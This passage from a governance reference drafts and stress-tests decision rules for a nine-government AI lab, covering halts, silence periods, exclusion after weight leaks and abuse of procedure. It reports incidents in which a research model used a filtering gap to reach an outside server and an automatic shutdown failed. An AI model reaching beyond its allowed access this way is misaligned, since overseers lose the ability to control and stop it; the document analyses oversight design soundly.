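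Ending a halt takes longer than ordering one. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. That took 11 days with a single management, so nine governments should expect to need at least as long after a real fault. The lab should not restart just because a date has passed.

But the lab has to be able to restart the model after a false alarm. If the panel finds no fault, the director can switch it back on without asking the governments. If the panel finds a fault, it has to confirm that the staff have fixed it, and five governments have to approve the restart. The member that ordered the halt can vote against the restart but can't block it alone.

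Suspending a member's access can also begin as an emergency measure. If the lab's records show that somebody has used F's passwords to copy weights, security staff should cut F off immediately and let the members debate the suspension afterwards. The suspension can safely lapse after 30 days, because in that time the lab can replace its keys, move the weights and fix the security flaw, whereas a dangerous model is just as dangerous after a month.

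Under consensus-minus-one, a single ally of F could block an extension of F's exclusion from the weights, so the votes of seven of the eight other members should be enough to extend it. Taking away F's vote is more serious and does little to secure the weights, so it should require all eight.

### Objections

**Majority voting would be simpler.** If any five of the nine members could decide everything, F could never block a decision alone. For compute allocation, this would work about as well as a silence procedure, which is why the table lists a vote as the fallback there. But if it applied to every decision, five governments could publish the weights of a model that the other four considered dangerous. The largest contributor would also probably refuse an equal vote, as Belfield expects of the United States. If members weighted the votes to satisfy it, they could end up with something like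 Forethought's 52%, where one government decides most questions. Members would also still have to decide what silence means, including whether votes have a deadline and what happens if the fifth vote hasn't arrived by then.

Intelsat's history suggests that voting and consensus can support each other. The United States held a majority of the votes from the start, yet members agreed unanimously on most decisions. They may have found it easier to agree because nobody could gain much by holding out.

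**Governments can't judge a safety case in a few days.** A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. If developers can't yet write a rigorous case, a ministry official can't check one that quickly.

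A longer deadline would do little to solve this problem, because most ministries lack the experts and couldn't recruit them in a month. Members would do better to place a few of their own specialists in the lab, where they can follow the evidence as staff produce it. The panel can then ask governments narrower questions, such as whether they accept a risk that it has described but could not rule out. A small member would still depend on advice from the panel or a larger partner, which is another reason not to count that member's silence as approval when the lab can't reverse the result.

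Under the procedure above, an unfounded halt lasts only as long as the panel needs to look for a fault. It would amount to a veto if it lasted until the state that ordered it changed its mind. If the panel takes five days and F orders three such halts a year, the lab loses 15 days, or about 4% of its machine time. F could still threaten a halt at the worst moment, such as the last week before a release. The members could respond by taking away the right to order halts alone from any government whose halts repeatedly prove unfounded. The draft treaty limits abuse in a similar way, by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

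The case is harder when F knows something it can't reveal. Its intelligence service may have learned that a foreign group has broken into the model, and explaining how it knows would expose the source. If F withholds its evidence, the panel would find nothing and the director would restart the model. F should be able to confide in one other member, and if that government confirms the warning, the halt should continue while the panel looks further. This gives two allied governments considerable power, but that may be acceptable because they could only use it to keep a model off.

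**An exclusion rule invites false accusations.** Members might falsely accuse F of leaking weights because they want its share of the computing time or because of an unrelated quarrel. Seven governments would have to go along with the accusation for more than 30 days, but seven allies of a powerful member might do so. The founders can reduce the temptation by letting a suspended member keep its ownership share, profits and reserved computing time, with the lab running the member's approved projects for it. The others would then gain nothing material from excluding it.

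Evidence is a harder problem. In the OSCE's cases, the accused had openly sent troops or jailed opponents, but a leak of weights would appear mainly in computer records, which the country hosting the data centre might be able to alter. Several members should therefore keep their own copies of the access records, and the lab should write these records in a form that nobody can change unnoticed. The panel should compare the copies before anyone votes, and F should see the same records as its accusers. If the copies differ, the members have to investigate the host as well as F.

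## Draft rules for a nine-member lab, tested on four cases

The eight clauses below are an illustration written for this reference, and no government or lab has proposed them. The previous section gave each kind of decision its own procedure, but these clauses sort a joint AI lab's decisions into only two classes, reversible and irreversible. That makes them short enough to test by hand but cruder in places. The "panel" is the same standing group of technical experts as before.

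1. The director or any member may start a silence period by sending all nine members a written text. The sender labels the text reversible or irreversible and states the exact time at which the period ends.
2. The period lasts 72 hours for a reversible step and ten days for an irreversible one. A step is reversible if the lab can end it within a day and no copy of a model leaves the lab's control. A change to these rules counts as irreversible.
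3. Any member may extend the period by 48 hours by asking before it ends. Each text can have one extension, which applies to all members.
4. A member objects by writing to the others before the period ends, and must send its reasons in writing within 48 hours after that. A member that is absent or doesn't answer has not objected.
5. An objection to a reversible step stops it for 72 hours. The objection then lapses unless a second member has supported it in writing.
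6. One member's objection stops an irreversible step. Such a step also needs a written yes from at least five members.
7. Any member may halt a training run or a deployed model at once. The halt lapses after 14 days unless three members, who may include the one that ordered it, renew it for another 14. The run or model then stays off until the panel reports that it found no fault or that staff have repaired it.
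8. If inspectors report that a member has broken a listed commitment, that member has 72 hours to reply. If seven of the other eight then accept the report in writing, the accused takes no part in decisions about the breach until a review date, at most 90 days later.

The exact deadline and the rule on absence in clauses 1 and 4 come from the OSCE's procedure. The five yeses in clause 6 are a minimum, and a cautious drafter would require all nine for sharing model weights.

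The nearest working precedent for the deadlines comes from banking. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks. Its Supervisory Board drafts the decisions and its Governing Council adopts them. Under the regulation reprinted in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1*, a draft counts as adopted unless the Governing Council objects within a set period of at most ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency. The Council must give its reasons for objecting in writing. If national supervisors dispute an objection, a mediation panel with one member per participating country decides by simple majority. The regulation supports the deadlines and the requirement for reasons in the lab's draft rules. It has little bearing on how many governments should be able to block a decision, because the Governing Council objects as a body.

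Each case below compares the draft with pure consensus and with a rule that requires yes votes from six of the nine members. Under both alternatives, the owners decide only at a weekly meeting, as the OSCE's Permanent Council does. Each case starts just after a meeting, so neither alternative can pass anything before hour 168. A council that also voted by email would be faster, so this comparison of times somewhat favours the draft.

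### Case 1: a limited release while one ministry is closed

At noon on a Thursday, the director proposes giving 100 vetted companies access to a new model through the lab's own servers. The lab can cut the companies off within a day, so the step counts as reversible and the silence period ends at noon on Sunday. State F's ministry is closed from Friday to Monday.

If F has a delegate on duty at the lab, the delegate can move the deadline to noon on Tuesday with a one-line request, without needing instructions. The ministry reopens at nine that morning, at hour 117, and has three hours to read the text. If nobody is on duty, the release starts at hour 72 and the ministry finds out 45 hours later.

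| Rule | When the members decide | Fewest members who can block | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | Hour 72, or 120 with the extension | 2 | The release goes ahead |
| Consensus | Hour 168 | 1 | It goes ahead unless F objects |
| Six of nine | Hour 168 | 4 | It goes ahead if six vote yes |

Of the three, only the draft allows the text to pass before F's officials return. Under consensus, they would have 51 hours to read it and could then block it alone. They would also have time to read it under the six-vote rule, but they couldn't block it if six other members agreed.

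F can still halt the model on Tuesday morning. That limits the harm but can't undo anything the companies' users did with the model in the 45 hours before. If the director had proposed giving the companies the model's weights, the period would have run for ten days, and F's officials would have had 123 hours left after the holiday.

A holiday that several countries share is more dangerous. A text the director circulates at noon on 23 December passes at noon on 26 December, when most of the nine ministries may be closed. The members could publish their holidays a year ahead and add a line to clause 2 saying that no silence period may end on a day when three or more ministries are closed.

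### Case 2: one member objects to a large training run

The director proposes a training run that will occupy most of the lab's chips for three months. The run can be stopped within a day, so it too counts as reversible. F objects at hour 70 and attaches results from a smaller run of the same design, in which the model found a gap in the network filter and contacted an outside server.

Something similar led to OpenAI's pause in September 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model used a gap in the company's internet filtering to reach an outside chatbot while working on a research question. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and to plan a new run. It treated evidence like F's as grounds for dropping a run, despite strong commercial reasons to continue.

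| Rule | When the members decide | Fewest members who can block | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | Hour 142 | 2 | The run starts unless a second member supports F |
| Consensus | Hour 168 | 1 | F stops it for as long as it likes |
| Six of nine | Hour 168 | 4 | The run starts, by eight votes to one |

Under the draft, F has 72 hours to convince one other government. Suppose each of the other eight independently has a 5% chance of backing a weak objection and a 30% chance of backing a strong one. The run then stops in 34% of the weak cases and 94% of the strong ones. Under the six-vote rule, F needs three backers, and the run stops in 0.6% of the weak cases and 45% of the strong ones. Under consensus, F's objection alone always stops the run. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments talk to each other and listen to the panel, but they show why requiring two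 objectors is useful. It filters out most weak objections and few strong ones.

F can make it easier for another government to agree by asking for something short of cancellation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes how the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained smaller models and gathered more evidence that they behaved as intended. Doing the same would set the lab's schedule back a few weeks.

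A written safety argument attached to the proposal would also help. OpenAI's guidelines for such documents cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, in which a model pursued something its developers did not intend. With such a document, F could point to the exact claim that its evidence contradicts, for example that the filter blocks all outside contact, and a second ministry would have to check only that claim, not the whole training plan.

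F can delay the run even if no other government supports it. Suppose F asks for the extension, objects in the last minute at hour 120, lets the objection lapse at hour 192, and halts the run as soon as it starts. The halt lapses at hour 528. Without F's moves the run would have started at hour 72, so F has delayed it by 19 days. A lab that proposes its runs a month before the chips are free would lose only the 14 days of the halt.

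### Case 3: a member copies the weights and an ally defends it

Inspectors report that somebody using F's credentials copied the weights of the lab's best model to a server outside the lab. State G, F's ally, says the access records prove nothing. The other seven members believe the inspectors.

Security staff cut F's access within the hour. They may do this for 30 days without a vote. F has until hour 72 to reply. By hour 96 the seven members have accepted the report in writing, and F loses its say in decisions about this breach. F keeps its seat and its vote on everything else, unlike Yugoslavia after July 1992.

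The director then proposes suspending F's access until the review date. That step is reversible, so the period ends at hour 168. G objects just before the deadline but finds no second member to support it, so its objection lapses at hour 240. Even if G had also asked for the extension, the suspension would have taken effect at hour 288, long before F's access was due to return at hour 720.

| Rule | When the members decide | Fewest members who can block | Result |
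| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | Hour 96 on the breach, hour 240 on access | 2 of the other 8 | F stays locked out until the review date |
| Consensus | Hour 168 | 1, who may be F | F blocks the suspension and regains access after 30 days |
| Six of nine | Hour 168 | 4, who may include F | F stays locked out, by seven votes to two |

Under the 1992 form of consensus-minus-one, G alone would have blocked the suspension. The draft rule avoids this, but the six-vote rule works better in this case. It is faster, and F would need three friends to escape suspension instead of two. The draft rule is easier to escape because it gives innocent members more protection: seven acceptances out of eight are harder to collect for an invented charge than six votes out of nine. The draft rule's extra three days do little harm, since security staff can cut access before anyone votes.

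The six-vote rule also assumes that every member has one vote. Forethought's plan counts enforcing the project's agreements as a major decision, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could block a finding against itself. A lab with weighted votes therefore needs an exclusion rule more than one with equal votes does.

### Case 4: one member halts a deployed model

F's cyber agency finds that criminals have used a model to break into a water utility, and F halts the model, which companies and hospitals in all nine countries use. G and H also want it kept off, but the other six members want it back on. An older model takes its place in the meantime.

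A halt should take seconds. OpenAI built its stopping system to keep working when other systems fail. But in the September incident, TechSpot reports, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A joint lab should plan for halts that take hours as well as seconds, and the order has to reach a person who can switch off the machines.

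F doesn't have to prove its case first. OpenAI applies a similar rule to its own staff. After a top-priority alert, the teams on call have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

The halt would lapse at hour 336, but F, G and H renew it on day 12, so the model stays off until at least hour 672.

| Rule | When the members decide | Fewest members who can block | Result |
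| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | At once, then hour 336 | Nobody for 14 days; then 7, by not renewing | The model stays off |
| Consensus | Hour 168 | 1 | The model stays on |
| Six of nine | Hour 168 | 4 | The model stays on, with three of the six votes needed to stop it |

The last two results depend on the default outcome. If keeping a halted model off required a decision, the six members who want it back would win under either alternative rule. If restarting it required a decision, F could block the restart alone under consensus, but under the six-vote rule the six would have exactly enough votes to restart it.

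This case exposes a flaw in clause 7. F, G and H can renew the halt every 14 days for years, even after the panel has found nothing wrong, so three governments could take a working model away from the other six. A better clause would let three members renew once and require five for any later renewal. The longest halt without majority support would then be 28 days, unless the panel had found a fault that staff hadn't repaired.

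Whether 14 days is long enough depends on the fault. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and for eleven days in September, so 14 days is realistic for closing a known gap. But OpenAI's largest run and many other jobs were still on hold when the August pause ended. The panel's report matters more than the date, because without a report the model stays off even after the halt lapses.

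### Abusing the draft

In the four cases, everyone follows the rules in good faith. Members or staff who wanted to abuse the rules could do so in at least five ways.

| Abuse | Warning sign | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filing many proposals at once | Several texts share a deadline, often at a weekend | Allow only five open texts at a time |
| Hiding an irreversible step in a package | A "reversible" text has annexes or contains several actions | One step per text; otherwise the strictest part decides the label |
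| Trading an objection for a favour | A member withdraws an objection although the text hasn't changed | Record every withdrawal and the reason for it |
| Calling an irreversible step reversible | The team that wants the step chose the label | Let the panel set the label |
| Two allies always supporting each other | The same pair appears on most sustained objections | After 30 days, require a third supporter |

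Suppose the director files 40 texts on a Friday, and F's small delegation can read only ten in 72 hours, so thirty go unread. If F would object to 5% of all texts, it would miss about one or two that it opposes.

A high volume of decisions adopted by silence isn't suspicious in itself. The ECB took 2,549 decisions about particular banks in 2025. The Governing Council adopted 1,154 of them by not objecting, or four to five every working day. Heads of work units took the other 1,395 under delegated powers, without going to the Council. Most of the decisions were routine, and almost half concerned whether people were fit to run a bank. A joint lab should likewise let its director settle small matters without asking nine governments.

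For the rest, a limit of five open texts still allows about 600 reversible decisions a year, three times the 200 handled by the body in the earlier example. But the limit lets someone delay an unwelcome text by filling all five places with trivial ones. Any three members should therefore be able to move a text to the front, and halts never wait in the queue.

### Packages and false labels

A package might renew a contract with a cloud company, update the testing schedule, and send the company a copy of the model "for maintenance". A tired official might read only the first page and see just a contract renewal. The OSCE's rules partly guard against this by requiring the agenda of a Permanent Council meeting to separately list the title of each document up for adoption. This prevents anyone from slipping in a second document, but a single document can still cover two subjects.

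The ECB allows its Supervisory Board to put several decisions in one written procedure. Members normally get at least five working days, and any three of the 27 voting members can move the matter to the next meeting. The lab could adopt this too, since some packages are real trades. For example, F might agree to host a data centre only if the others pay for its power supply, and splitting the text would then destroy the deal. The members could adopt the package as long as the strictest rules for any part of it apply to the whole.

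False labels are harder to catch because staff often believe them. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have critical hacking abilities. It then began to monitor all use of the model with tools, which it had previously required only for training and evaluation. Letting staff use Astra would have looked routine on 6 August and risky on 8 August, although the model was the same. The panel should therefore be able to relabel a step after the members have adopted it. The lab would then suspend the step and put it to the members again as irreversible.

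The draft's definition of "irreversible" is also too narrow, because it ignores harm outside the lab, such as a break-in that an employee of a company in case 1 carries out with the model. If the definition covered such harm, almost every release would count as irreversible and F could veto it. A compromise is to keep such releases under the 72-hour procedure but also require six written yeses, the threshold the previous section suggested for outside release. With one ministry closed, the lab could still easily get six.

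The lab could also assign the labels in advance to the stages of a model's use, as OpenAI does with its safeguards, so that nobody would have to argue about a label while a deadline was running. The panel would decide only the cases that fit no stage.

### Favours and pairs

F can't get much in return for dropping an objection to a reversible step, because the objection only delays the step by 72 hours. It can get much more for dropping an objection to an irreversible step. If the lab never shares its weights, F will have few irreversible steps to object to, but clause 2 also treats rule changes as irreversible. When the members want to fix a clause, F can ask for extra computing time in return for its consent.

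Requiring written reasons helps a little. F has to invent an argument about the text, and if F drops it the day after receiving the computing time, the others will notice. The ECB's regulation also names the main kind of reason expected, a concern about monetary policy. The lab could list acceptable grounds, such as safety, security and cost, but F would then describe its grievance as a safety concern. Nobody can reliably prove a motive, so requiring reasons makes this trade embarrassing but doesn't prevent it.

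The draft's most serious weakness is that under clause 5 any two members can permanently block any reversible step. Nine members form 36 possible pairs, so if members found their supporters at random, each pair would account for about 3% of sustained objections. A pair that accounts for a third of them is probably working together, though perhaps for a good reason. For example, two neighbours that share a power grid may both object to the lab's electricity use because both would suffer in a blackout.

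The repair in the table lets two members block a step for 30 days, after which the block needs a third member to continue. Blocks that expire have a precedent in the UN (2023) guidelines for the Security Council committee on sanctions against Haiti. Any member of that committee may place a hold on a proposal, and the secretariat tells the other members who did so. While the hold lasts, others may add their own, and the member that placed it can ask for more information. A proposal still pending after six months counts as approved. A member can defeat a proposal by objecting outright, so the time limit affects only members that want to delay one without objecting.

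Two allies can also prolong a halt by taking turns. F halts a model for 14 days, and when the halt lapses, G orders another. F could even order the second halt itself. The draft needs to say that a second halt over the same facts counts as a renewal, which requires three members, and that the panel decides whether the facts are new.

If inspectors accuse two allies, F and G, of the same breach, the pair has a smaller advantage than Russia and Belarus have at the OSCE. F and G would each vote on the other's case, but each report would still pass with the other seven members in favour. If a third member sided with them, both reports would fail. The members could prevent this by barring F and G from both votes and requiring six of the remaining seven. Inspectors would need separate evidence against each, because otherwise a majority could accuse an ally of helping just to remove its vote.

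### What no clause repairs

Once F has copied the weights, the members can lock F out of the next model but can't make it delete the copy. Only better security beforehand would help. Under Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights among the founders, F would need five accomplices to read them, but the plan depends on a technique that may not be feasible. Even if the technique works, the lab still has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

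A halt order works only if the switch that stops the model works. The members should require a monthly drill in which the lab stops a real model at an unannounced time, though a drill can miss some faults.

The rules also depend on somebody noticing a problem, and monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much as the work being monitored, though this varies widely from job to job. The members can budget for it, but budgets shrink, and a government that is paying for the chips will ask every year why so much of their capacity goes to monitoring. If the members cut it, a ministry without its own experts won't know what it lost.

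The country that hosts the main data centre has its own police and soldiers there. If it decides to keep a model running after a halt, the other eight can stop paying and withdraw their staff. Kill switches in all nine capitals would also let them shut the model down, unless the host had found and disconnected the switches.

Every clause in the draft also depends on at least one member objecting, ordering a halt or accepting a report. If all nine governments want the same dangerous model, because it earns money for all of them or because a rival lab is ahead, the text passes at hour 72 and no member halts the model.
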